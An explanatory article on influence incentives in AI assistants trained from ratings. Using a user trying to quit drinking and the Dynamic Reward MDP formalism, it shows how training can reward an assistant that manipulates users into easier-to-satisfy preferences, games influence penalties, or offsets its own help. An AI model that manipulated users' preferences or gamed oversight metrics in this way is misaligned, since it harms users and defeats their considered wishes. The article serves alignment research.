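# Influence incentives in AI assistants: when the best-rated behaviour is to change the user

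## How assistants learn from ratings, and the example of a user trying to stop drinking

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks requested in ordinary language. Developers shape its behaviour partly through ratings. People, or programs standing in for them, rate the assistant's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. An assistant can earn a good rating by doing what the user wants, or by changing what the user wants to something easier to satisfy. When the highest-scoring behaviour is one that changes the user, researchers call this an influence incentive. The word "incentive" describes how the scoring works and does not imply that the software has desires or plans.

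### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step t, the program faces a state sₜ. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far and anything else relevant about the situation. The program takes an action aₜ, such as sending a reply or placing an order with a shop. The situation then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ.

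Three more terms complete the picture. The reward function, R, is a rule that gives a number to each thing the assistant does; here the number stands for how well a person rates it. The policy, π, is the assistant's complete rule for what to do in each situation. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the score is added up. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

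E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

The E stands for an average over the possible outcomes when the assistant follows the policy. If the horizon H is 1, only the immediate rating counts. With a long horizon, the best policy can include an action that earns a bad rating today, provided it raises the following weeks' ratings by more in total than it lowers today's.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

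In a video game, the reward function can be the score. Nobody knows how to write a comparable formula for a good conversation, so developers estimate one from people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the source of most of the theory of influence incentives used here, credits the original method to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and the standard version for language models to Ouyang and colleagues (2022). RLHF has three steps.

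The first is to collect ratings of the assistant's answers from an evaluator, who may be the user, a paid annotator or another model. Often the evaluator picks the better of two answers to the same request; sometimes the rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a learned program that predicts a person's ratings. It takes in a conversation and a candidate answer and returns a number, r. The most common way of connecting such numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

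probability that the evaluator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predicted probabilities match the evaluators' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the assistant produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score highly. People don't need to read these new answers, so a limited number of human judgements can guide training on far more text than anyone could rate by hand.

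The length of the horizon in RLHF depends on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a whole reply is one step, the standard method has a horizon of one, since it scores only the next reply. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the same training has a horizon as long as the reply. A developer could also train on the total score of an entire conversation, or of months of interactions with one user. These longer horizons give a gradual change in the user the most time to raise later scores.

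### One person, one reward function

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single number. It has no term for the day on which the evaluator made the choice, or for the evaluator's mood or beliefs at the time. This reflects an assumption made throughout the method, that a person has "a single, static reward function", which training can estimate once and then pursue. Carroll and colleagues centre their criticism on this assumption.

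Their working definition of a person's reward function at a given moment is whatever the best available learning technique would return if it were used to find out how the person would judge, at that moment, each thing the assistant might do. They do not claim to know what the person ultimately values. It would be surprising if a reward function defined this way stayed fixed. As an extreme case, they imagine running the technique on the same person twice, 80 years apart.

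People's answers seem to change over much shorter gaps too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports an experiment that put the same scenarios to the same people at different times, and on average participants changed their response around 6–20% of the time. For several of them, the decision-making model that best fitted their answers also shifted significantly, and simple AI models predicted people's answers less well as time went on. Some of this is probably inattention, the "noise" in the title, rather than a change of mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether one number can capture a person's values even at a single moment, since some values may have no common scale, and proposes that assistants follow standards suited to their social role instead. The case for worrying about influence requires only the weaker claim that the number changes over time, even if one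 exists at each moment.

Assuming a fixed reward function becomes a problem when the assistant's own replies help change people. The simplification might still be harmless if people changed slowly and for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

### The user who wants to stop drinking

Suppose a person with an alcohol addiction uses an assistant for household errands, including grocery orders, and rates its replies. One morning, determined to stop drinking, the user asks the assistant to refuse any later request for alcohol. Some weeks later, after a bad day, the user asks it to order alcohol.

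The assistant can decline (refuse to order alcohol and offer support), indulge (say that a drink is fine and order it), or do nothing. The user may be in a resolved state, in which they want to stay sober, or a drinking state, in which they want to drink. Their requests are sincere in both states.

The assistant can earn a good rating by helping the user keep the resolution. It declines to order alcohol, the craving passes, and the user, still sober, is later glad of the refusal and rates it well, even if they rated it poorly that evening. The assistant can also earn a good rating by persuading the user to drop the resolution. It says that one drink does no harm and places the order. Over the next weeks, the user thinks less about the resolution, asks for alcohol more often, and is pleased each time it arrives.

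The ratings on this second route are honest. The user understands what the assistant did, and the reward model may be predicting the ratings without error. Better measurement would help with the more familiar problem of inaccurate feedback, but here the ratings are already accurate, and the assistant has changed the user who gives them.

An assistant can learn to persuade the user without anyone programming it to, and without the algorithm having any concept of manipulation. Early in training the assistant's replies vary, and some decline while others reassure. If reassurance tends to be followed by a run of contented evenings, and refusal by a run of irritated ones, the total rating over the horizon is larger for reassurance, and the algorithm makes reassurance more likely. Whether the totals do favour persuasion depends on how large the ratings are and how long each state lasts.

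The fixed-reward assumption also causes a less obvious error. Suppose developers collect comparisons from this user in both states, half preferring the refusal and half preferring the order, and nothing in the recorded conversations distinguishes the two states. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits best when the reward model gives the two replies equal scores, though the user was not indifferent between them in either state.

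An assistant that orders alcohol has not necessarily influenced the user, though. If the user had already given up the resolution for their own reasons, the assistant would be responding to that change rather than causing it, whether or not placing the order was the right thing to do.

### Alice, and some neighbouring cases

The drinking example is invented and modelled on a story by Carroll and colleagues about a user called Alice. For health reasons, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. In the second half of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes her and supports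 her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did. But when she made her first request, she might have been horrified by this outcome, and Carroll and colleagues ask whether an assistant that has pleased only the later Alice is aligned with her at all.

The drinking example makes the problem clearer because the user foresaw the later request and tried to guard against it. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1985 about how people enforce rules on themselves, and note that those who cannot trust themselves to keep to a plan often turn to an outside enforcer. They suggest that an assistant could do this well because it can commit to a plan in a way that people cannot, at least as long as the user is unable to switch it off. They also observe that writing on self-control mostly deals with cases where the right course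 is clear. Most readers will probably side with the user's sober decision over the later craving. Alice's case is harder because she might reasonably conclude that anxiety about food was spoiling her life, and refusing to listen to her would then seem more stubborn than helpful.

Researchers have used similar situations in experiments. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) includes a simulated user who writes to a therapy chatbot about stress at work. The user knows they need to cut back on drinking but cannot face the workload without a drink, and asks what the chatbot thinks of a glass of wine now. A language model then estimates how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10. The user has not previously asked the chatbot to refuse, so the scenario includes the temptation but not the conflict between two instructions. Carroll (2024) described Pedro,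 a simulated user with a methamphetamine addiction, in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about training a model to get thumbs-up from its users.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates today's assistants and began with recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees. Its best-known source is *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a passage that Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote as their starting point, Russell argues that a recommender algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward. A system rewarded for clicks can look for content that suits the user, but it can also change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to get.

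*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) sets out what Russell's worry depends on. Its example is a program that selects posts to maximise clicks over some period, where a more emotional user may be easier to predict. The program has an incentive to control the user's opinions if the posts affect those opinions and the changed opinions affect the program's score. Both conditions hold in the drinking example, because what the assistant says affects whether the user keeps the resolution, and the user's state when rating affects the score the assistant receives. Removing either effect removes this incentive, although the assistant might still change the user as a side effect of pursuing something else.

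In a 2024 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, extended the argument to assistants and the main methods of training them. They replace the ordinary MDP with a Dynamic Reward MDP, a model of sequential decisions in which the person's reward function can change and the assistant can affect that change. They largely set aside commercial motives. A company that profits from keeping people hooked is an extra concern, but the problem they describe would remain for a developer who cared only about users' welfare.

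The example of the drinker does not specify what changes in the user between the first request and the second, or how a mathematical model should represent that change. The user might have relapsed without the assistant, so measuring how much of the change the assistant caused requires a baseline. The example also leaves open for which ratings, and over what time horizon, persuasion scores higher than support, why an evaluator might mark down the refusal that the user asked for, and whether real assistants behave as the theory predicts. If they do, it matters whether a different training objective could remove the incentive, and whether there are kinds of influence that a person trying to stop drinking could accept, or even ask for.

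## Cognitive states: what can change in a user and how the change is modelled

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, so it can represent only one opinion of each thing the assistant does. In the drinking example, the user has one opinion of an order of alcohol on the morning of the resolution and another on the evening after the bad day. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues represents both opinions and tracks which one the user currently holds.

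### The parts of a Dynamic Reward MDP

A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of external states, such as the conversation so far and the contents of the shopping basket.
- Θ (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, is everything inside the user that affects how they rate the assistant.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T is the transition function, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). It gives the probability of the next external state and the next cognitive state together, given the present ones and the assistant's action.
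- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

Because the transition function takes the action aₜ as an input, the assistant's action this week can affect which reward function the user has next week. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has only one member.

R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to a step, whether or not they are in that state when the step happens. The user's morning request depends on this because, while resolved, they were judging an order that the assistant might place on a later evening, when they would want it. The user can also judge, while drinking, a refusal that happens in a sober week. Every step therefore has as many ratings as there are cognitive states, and the model does not specify in advance which of them should count.

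### What a cognitive state includes

Carroll and colleagues define Θ as a set of cognitive states rather than preferences because the techniques that estimate reward functions cannot separate preferences from everything else that shapes a person's answers. Inferring aims from choices will imply that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who eats a doughnut after swearing off them preferred the doughnut all along. The estimated reward combines preferences with beliefs, moods and bodily drives such as hunger and craving.

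Some of these changes are hardly changes of preference. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want the assistant to serve another one, but nobody would say their values had changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that fullness and changes of belief should usually not count as changes in the reward function, but they let the boundary depend on the learning technique. Whatever the technique can separate out may move into the external state s, and the rest stays in θ.

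Moving something out of θ does not stop the assistant from manipulating it. Suppose developers treat the user's beliefs about alcohol as part of s. If the assistant persuades the user that a nightly drink is harmless, it has deceived the user, but θ and the reward function stay the same. The developers would need an objective that gives no credit for the deception, for instance one that scores each step as the user would rate it if their beliefs were correct.

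In the drinking example, θ covers the craving, the low mood after a bad day and any belief that one drink does no harm, including a belief that came from the assistant. The example does not separate these three.

Carroll and colleagues also sketch how developers might identify the cognitive states. Developers would group people by their current state, fit one reward function to each group, and estimate the transitions from records of how people moved between states. This assumes that different people can share a state and that developers can observe which state a person is in. The second assumption is demanding because an assistant can observe a request for wine but not the craving behind it.

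### The drinking example in numbers

In the running example, each step is a week and the external situation is the same every week, so only θ matters. There are two cognitive states, resolved and drinking, and three actions. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Rating by the resolved user | Rating by the drinking user | State the following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | +2 | −5 | Resolved |
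| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | A resolved user relapses with probability 0.2; a drinking user recovers with probability 0.1 |
| Indulge | −5 | +4 | Drinking |

If the assistant always does nothing, a resolution lasts five weeks on average and a spell of drinking lasts ten weeks. The probabilities behind these durations produce the natural reward distribution, which is the baseline for measuring the assistant's influence.

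To keep the arithmetic short, the example gives the assistant far more power than any real one has. A single refusal, with support, always restores the resolution, and a single order always ends it. The ratings are meant as plausible reports from a person in each state, not as measures of the person's welfare. Carroll and colleagues defend the numbers in their own examples the same way.

### When no policy is best for every state

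In a DR-MDP, each reward function has its own best policy. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where the same θ rates every step, including the steps at which the user is in some other state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the user could reach.

The drinking example is ambiguous. Over ten weeks, always declining totals +20 by the resolved user's ratings and −50 by the drinking user's. Always indulging totals −50 and +40, and always doing nothing totals 0 by both. The resolved user's ratings never exceed +2 a week, so +20 is the highest possible total, and only declining every week reaches it. The drinking user's ratings never exceed +4 a week, and only indulging every week reaches the maximum of +40. These two policies differ in the first week, so no policy is best by both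 users' ratings.

A difference in ratings between states creates this ambiguity only if it changes which action is rated highest. Imagine a user who craves a drink and hates being refused, but who still thinks, even when the craving is strongest, that the assistant should refuse. Their ratings in the drinking state might be +1 for declining, 0 for doing nothing and −1 for indulging. Always declining would then be best by both sets of ratings, and the ambiguity would disappear, even though the user still rates a refusal lower on bad evenings than on good ones.

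Ambiguity also leaves open which side is right, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics may not be enough to settle this. They compare two examples. Bob's recommender can show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10; as a believer, he would rate the same two options at +100 and −100. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10; once energised, she rates them at +100 and −100. The two models have the same numbers and transitions, so a rule that uses only these must treat both cases the same. Yet many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone and would be at least tempted to let the trainer nudge Diana.

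### Whether the person has one true reward function

A natural response is that the resolved user's ratings reflect what the person really wants and that craving distorts the ratings. On this view, the user has one true reward function, and one column of the table measures it more accurately than the other. Developers would therefore need to recover the true function and train the assistant on it.

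Carroll and colleagues doubt that a true reward function exists, but they mainly argue that nobody could identify it. Correcting people's feedback for its errors would require a model of how their choices depart from their aims. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, treats these departures as random noise, but craving is not random. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who show that it is impossible in general to learn a person's biases from their behaviour. In the drinking example, for instance, the same record of requests fits both a person who wants to be sober and often fails, and a person who wants to drink and sometimes feels guilty about it.

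The other route would be to put the person in a condition where their feedback contains no errors. Roderick Firth described one such condition in 1952, that of an omniscient "ideal observer". Eliezer Yudkowsky described another in 2004, when he proposed that machines should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. No actual user can be put in either condition. Carroll and colleagues add that even flawless learning might find a different function for each cognitive state, with no underlying function that unifies them.

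The argument about access is convincing for assistants that must handle every kind of request, but it is weaker for addiction alone. Even without knowing the user's true reward function, developers can have some evidence about which state deserves more trust, such as the user's own request to be refused. But a developer who relies on that request has made a judgement about alcohol, and would have to judge again for Alice's fast food and Diana's evening on the couch.

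### Putting the cognitive state into the ordinary state

A reader who knows reinforcement learning may object that the DR-MDP is unnecessary, because an MDP's state can contain anything relevant, including θ. The state would be the pair (s, θ), and one fixed reward function would give +2 for declining when the user is resolved, +4 for indulging when the user is drinking, and so on.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this either makes a hidden choice about whose ratings to use or leaves that question unsettled. Suppose an assistant indulges a user for two weeks, and the user is resolved in the first week and drinking in the second. The total is −5 + 4 = −1 if each week is scored by the user's rating at the time, −10 if both weeks are scored by the resolved user's ratings, and +8 if both are scored by the drinking user's ratings. A single reward function can assign only one number to "indulge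 a drinking user", and the most natural entry is +4. That entry adopts the real-time objective, which scores each action by the user's state at that moment. It leaves out the −5 that the resolved user gave to the same event, and with it the opinion behind the morning request. If the objector says the entry is still open, then so is the question of whose rating to use.

The objection is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a way of scoring whole histories, an ordinary MDP can reproduce it by storing the complete history in the state and giving the full score as the reward at the end. The DR-MDP therefore adds no computational power, but it keeps the competing ratings in view while developers choose how to score histories.

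Adding ratings from different states also requires them to share a scale, which fitting the reward model separately for each state would not guarantee. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all three of the drinking user's ratings would leave every predicted choice unchanged but raise the real-time total for those two weeks from −1 to +9. The example avoids this by adopting the convention that "do nothing" scores zero in both states.

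If the resolved user minds so much about ending up drinking, their rating of the first order should arguably be far below −5, low enough to outweigh all the later weeks. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the resolved user can set the rating at −500 to win the sum, the drinking user can raise theirs in response, and the two can keep escalating without limit.

### The case that tastes do not change

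A deeper objection, from economists, is that people's tastes are stable, so a theory of changing reward functions describes something that doesn't happen. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as constant over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. They argued that a researcher who says "tastes changed" stops looking for an explanation, and that the assumption of stable tastes, which they did not present as provable, should be judged by how much it explains.

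They took on addiction because it looks like the clearest counterexample. On their account, a heroin user or a drinker wants euphoria rather than the drug itself, and produces it from the drug and a stock of "euphoric capital". Each episode runs the stock down, so the same euphoria takes more of the drug next time. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as it becomes more expensive, they take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. Their taste for euphoria stays the same throughout.

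Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this into a full model. A person's wellbeing at time t is

u(t) = u[ y(t), c(t), K(t) ]

where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and K is a stock of past consumption. (Becker and Murphy write the stock as S, which here already stands for the set of external states.) In the simplest version the stock grows with use and wears off at a rate δ:

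dK/dt = c(t) − δK(t)

The function u never changes. The person chooses a lifetime path of consumption that maximises total discounted wellbeing, taking into account that today's drink raises K tomorrow. For a harmful good, a larger stock makes the person worse off, but it can also make the next drink more worth having. When this added value outweighs the added future harm, drinking more now leads to drinking more later, which is how Becker and Murphy define addiction. If the effect is strong, there is a tipping point above which consumption climbs and below which it falls to zero. A temporary shock can push someone past the tipping point and leave them addicted after it ends. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of Vietnam.

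Under this theory, the bad day and the past drinks in the drinking example changed the user's circumstances. The sober user and the drinking user would share one function and agree about what should happen at every level of K, so there would be no normative ambiguity. The theory also changes the verdict on the assistant, because Stigler and Becker reason that someone who uses heroin with accurate foresight of the harm is better off than if others prevented them. By that reasoning, an assistant that declined such a person's order would be doing them a disservice.

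It also leaves the morning request unexplained, because a person whose present and future choices follow one consistent plan has no reason to ask anyone to refuse them later. Becker and Murphy accept that their disagreement with rival accounts is more than verbal. They contrast their consistent planner with accounts, including Schelling's, in which a non-addicted personality joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken an addicted one. People do join Alcoholics Anonymous, and the theory as Becker and Murphy state it does not obviously explain why.

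### What research on addiction adds

The best evidence for rational addiction is that smokers seem to look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which would be surprising if smokers ignored distant harm. The later study *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found earlier statistical support for the model "very fragile" and tried a cleaner test, using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Cigarette consumption fell once states announced the rises. But Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly.

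These results count against the idea that smokers consider only the present. They do not show that tastes are constant, because a person who expects to want something different next month also has reason to plan for it. The user who asks the assistant to refuse is planning for such a change.

A user can also have fixed tastes without planning consistently. Acuff, MacKillop and Murphy (2023), in *A contextualized reinforcer pathology approach to addiction*, describe hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that. A common formula divides a reward of size A by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, a drink is worth 4, and staying sober brings a benefit worth 10 five days after the drink would have come. Ten days before the drink, it is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the benefit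 is worth 10/16, or 0.63. On the evening of the drink, it is worth 4 and the benefit is worth 10/6, or 1.67. The user now prefers the drink, although the sizes of the rewards and k have not changed. This account does explain why the user would want an assistant that refuses.

Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, summarises an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues that is hard to explain by discounting or consistent planning. Thirteen people with heroin addiction, who were taking the substitute drug buprenorphine, chose between cash and an extra dose. Both would arrive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Participants valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after a dose, and at $60 just before one, while craving. Discounting affects both options equally because they arrive at the same time. A consistent planner would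 have given the same answer each time, since the participants could expect to be equally deprived when the day came. In the notation of the DR-MDP, this is one future step with two ratings, from two values of θ. The sample is tiny, and the researchers read the gap as a failure to foresee how strong the craving would be, which is closer to a mistaken belief than to a new taste. A cognitive state that includes beliefs can represent either.

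Craving also appears to change some valuations but not others. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked 29 methadone patients to bid up to $15 for snacks and household goods, with a real chance of having to buy them. Each patient had earlier rated how strongly each item reminded them of using drugs. When a patient's craving rose, they bid more for items they associated with using drugs, but not for unrelated items they had found just as desirable. Negative mood did not explain the pattern. The effect weakened, and was only just statistically significant, after the researchers adjusted for whether the patient had recently taken methadone. This selectivity matters for normative ambiguity because a craving that raises the value of one kind of thing can change which action ranks highest, whereas a bad mood that lowered every rating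 equally would not change the best policy.

A reward function for the drinking state assumes that the drinking user's requests express a valuation and not just habit. The review *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* collects experiments that support this assumption. Researchers lowered the value of a drug by letting people have their fill of it, spoiling its taste or giving health warnings. They then offered choices without delivering the rewards, so that only expectations could guide people. Participants chose the drug less often, which a fixed habit would not predict, and those with more severe dependence were no less responsive. *Choice of alcohol over a natural reward* reports a similar result among social drinkers, where heavy drinkers favoured alcohol over snacks but still responded to how many points each choice earned.

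Surroundings also change these valuations. In *Elevated alcohol consumption following alcohol cue exposure*, Field and Jones (2017) studied 81 heavy drinkers and found that the sight and smell of alcohol led them to drink more, partly because their craving rose. *Influence of real-world cue exposure and mood states on drinking* found that in daily life, people with alcohol use disorder drank about 0.28 more drinks on a day for each extra type of cue they saw, but the link between cues and craving was not statistically significant. Craving is therefore probably only part of what changes in θ. These studies support the idea that a user's ratings can change, but none of them involved an assistant, so they don't show how far a chatbot's replies could change those ratings.

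Acuff and colleagues conclude that a drug's value depends on its cost, who else is present and the available alternatives, rather than being built into the drug. Stigler and Becker could accept much of that, since they told economists to look for costs and alternatives. Carroll and colleagues answer them by the standard they share, which is whether a model is useful. A model with fixed tastes may be simpler, but if it leaves out the assistant's effect on the user, training may reward that effect without anyone having chosen it. An economist can describe the drinking state as a large stock of past drinking instead. Each order the assistant places adds to that stock, so even in this description the assistant changes how the user will later rate it.

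## The natural reward distribution: how the user would change without the assistant

Carroll and colleagues separate the changes an assistant causes from those that would have happened anyway by comparing the assistant with one that never acts.

### Inaction, influence and the user nobody can influence

The inaction policy, written π_noop, always does nothing ("noop" is short for "no operation").

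Under any policy, the user passes through a sequence of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on to the end of the horizon. Chance plays a part, so one policy can lead to many different sequences. The natural reward distribution is the probability of each sequence under the inaction policy:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

Carroll and colleagues mostly call it the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the user if it gives the sequences different probabilities:

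P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

A user is uninfluenceable if no policy open to the assistant would change these probabilities. The user in the drinking example would be uninfluenceable if their weekly chances of relapse and recovery were the same whether the assistant declined, indulged or did nothing. They would still rate a refusal well in some weeks and badly in others, so the best policy would still depend on which set of ratings was used. Normative ambiguity can therefore exist without influence.

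The definition covers only θ, so if developers put the user's beliefs in the external state instead, it does not count deceiving the user about alcohol as influence.

### The drinking example without an assistant

Let p be the probability that the user is resolved this week. With the example's weekly chances of relapse (0.2) and recovery (0.1), next week's probability under the inaction policy is

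0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7p + 0.1

Starting from a resolved user, the probability of being resolved develops as follows:

| Policy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.562 | 0.493 | 0.445 | 0.412 | 1/3 |
| Always decline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always indulge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

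The long-run figure is one third, the value of p that the formula leaves unchanged. The gap between p and one third shrinks by 30% each week, so p would rise towards one third for a user who started in the drinking state.

Always declining and always indulging both depart from the natural distribution, so both influence the user. A departure does not by itself show harm, because always declining is what the user asked for on the morning of the resolution, while always indulging is what they asked the assistant to prevent.

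Distance from the baseline is no better as a measure of harm, because by that measure the refusals would eventually be worse for the user than the alcohol. In week 2, indulging moves the probability by 0.8 and declining moves it by 0.2. From week 5 onwards, declining moves it further, and in the long run the gap is two thirds for declining and one third for indulging.

The weekly figures also miss some kinds of influence, which is why the definition uses whole sequences. Suppose an assistant does nothing in week 1. In week 2 it indulges every user who has relapsed and a random 17.5% of those still resolved, and declines for the rest. In week 3 the share of resolved users is 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.66, the same as if the assistant had done nothing. But without the assistant, 2% of users would have relapsed in week 2 and recovered by week 3. The assistant has influenced its users by preventing all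 of these quick recoveries, and the weekly share does not show it.

Carroll and colleagues also give what they call a rough working definition of an incentive to influence someone "towards" a state. The incentive exists if that state is the most likely one at the end under the best-scoring policies but not under the natural distribution. The best-scoring policies depend on the training objective, but the same test can be applied to any fixed policy. Without the assistant, the user is more likely to be resolved up to week 4 and more likely to be drinking from week 5. An assistant that always indulges therefore influences the user towards drinking if the horizon ends in week 4. If the horizon ends in week 7, the assistant raises the probability of drinking from 59% to 100% but does not meet the definition, because drinking was already the most likely outcome.

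### An assistant that acts every week but has no influence by the definition

The numbers in the drinking example show another limit of the definition. The calculation below adds to the theory and is not from Carroll and colleagues.

An assistant could choose at random, so that it declines 80% of the time when the user is resolved, declines 10% of the time when the user is drinking, and otherwise indulges. Because declining always leaves the user resolved and indulging always leaves them drinking, a resolved user stays resolved with probability 0.8, and a drinking user recovers with probability 0.1. These are the natural probabilities, so every sequence of states is as likely as it would be if the assistant did nothing. By the definition, this assistant does not influence the user, although its choice determines the user's state every week.

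The effect on individuals is large. Take 1,000 resolved users, and assume that the assistant's random choice has nothing to do with who would have relapsed anyway:

| | Would have stayed resolved without the assistant | Would have relapsed without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant declines | 640 | 160 |
| Assistant indulges | 160 | 40 |

In both cases 200 people relapse, but they are mostly different people. The assistant causes 160 relapses and prevents 160 others, so after one week 320 of the 1,000 users are in a different state because of it. The definition compares probabilities across a population, so the two groups cancel out.

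Both resolved and drinking users give this assistant a positive rating in an average week. A resolved user rates it at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6, and a drinking user rates it at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = +3.1. Doing nothing would earn zero from both. The randomising assistant would therefore score higher than a silent one under a training objective that forbids any departure from the natural distribution and otherwise rewards satisfaction at the time. But a resolved user, judging in advance, would rate what the assistant does in drinking weeks at −4.3 a week.

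A real assistant would almost certainly not match the natural probabilities so exactly by accident, but a training method that penalised departures from them would push it in that direction. The case therefore matters most for objectives built on the natural distribution. Comparing each user with what would have happened to that same user without the assistant would reveal the 320 changed outcomes, but nobody can observe one person both with and without it. Researchers can estimate the probabilities for a group by leaving some people without the assistant, which is a good practical reason for defining influence at the group level.

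### What counts as doing nothing

The inaction policy is easy to write down but harder to identify in practice, because it could mean that the assistant stays silent this week, that it has been silent from the start, or that the user never had an assistant.

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop robots and other programs from causing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied programs that receive, at each step, the reward for their task minus a penalty:

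r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They showed that a badly chosen baseline produces bad behaviour of its own.

One option is to compare the world with its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The program could reach its goal without touching the dish. Under two of the three kinds of penalty they tried, it took the sushi off the belt because the world would have changed if the customer had eaten it. An assistant penalised for any change from the user's first day would have a similar reason to prevent the user from changing. If the user was resolved not to drink on that day, this might look like support. If the user was already drinking, the penalty would discourage the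 assistant from helping them recover or even letting them recover unaided.

A second option is to compare against a world in which the program has done nothing from the start, which is also the baseline in the definition of influence. This comparison doesn't penalise changes that would have happened anyway, but it can lead to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting, where the program undoes its own changes. In their test, the program earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a change. Under several versions of the penalty, the program rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

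In the equivalent case from the drinking example, an assistant declines every week until week 6, by which time all its users are resolved. Without the assistant, only 41% would be resolved in week 7. If the assistant is penalised for the difference between the weekly share of users who are resolved with it and the share without it, it can remove the penalty by indulging 59% of its users in week 6, which undoes its own help.

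The third option is the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the program does everything it actually did up to the last step and then does nothing. It avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the tests, but the simplest version misses delayed effects. If an assistant persuades a user who has resolved not to drink that one drink does no harm, and the user relapses three weeks later, the relapse doesn't count as a departure from the baseline because the baseline by then includes the belief. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by running forward the world where the program took its latest action and the world where it did nothing, with no further action in either, and comparing what happens.

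These options can give very different measurements of the same assistant. Take one that has indulged the user every week, so that by week 6 the probability of being resolved is zero:

| Baseline | Probability of being resolved in week 6 |
|---|---|
| The user as they were in week 1 | 1 |
| No action from the start | 0.445 |
| No action in week 5 only | 0.1 |
| A different assistant that always declines | 1 |

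Since the actual probability is zero, each figure is also the size of the measured effect. Most of the damage happened in week 1. The assistant seems to have done little if we judge it only by its last action, because the user was already drinking by then and would probably have continued.

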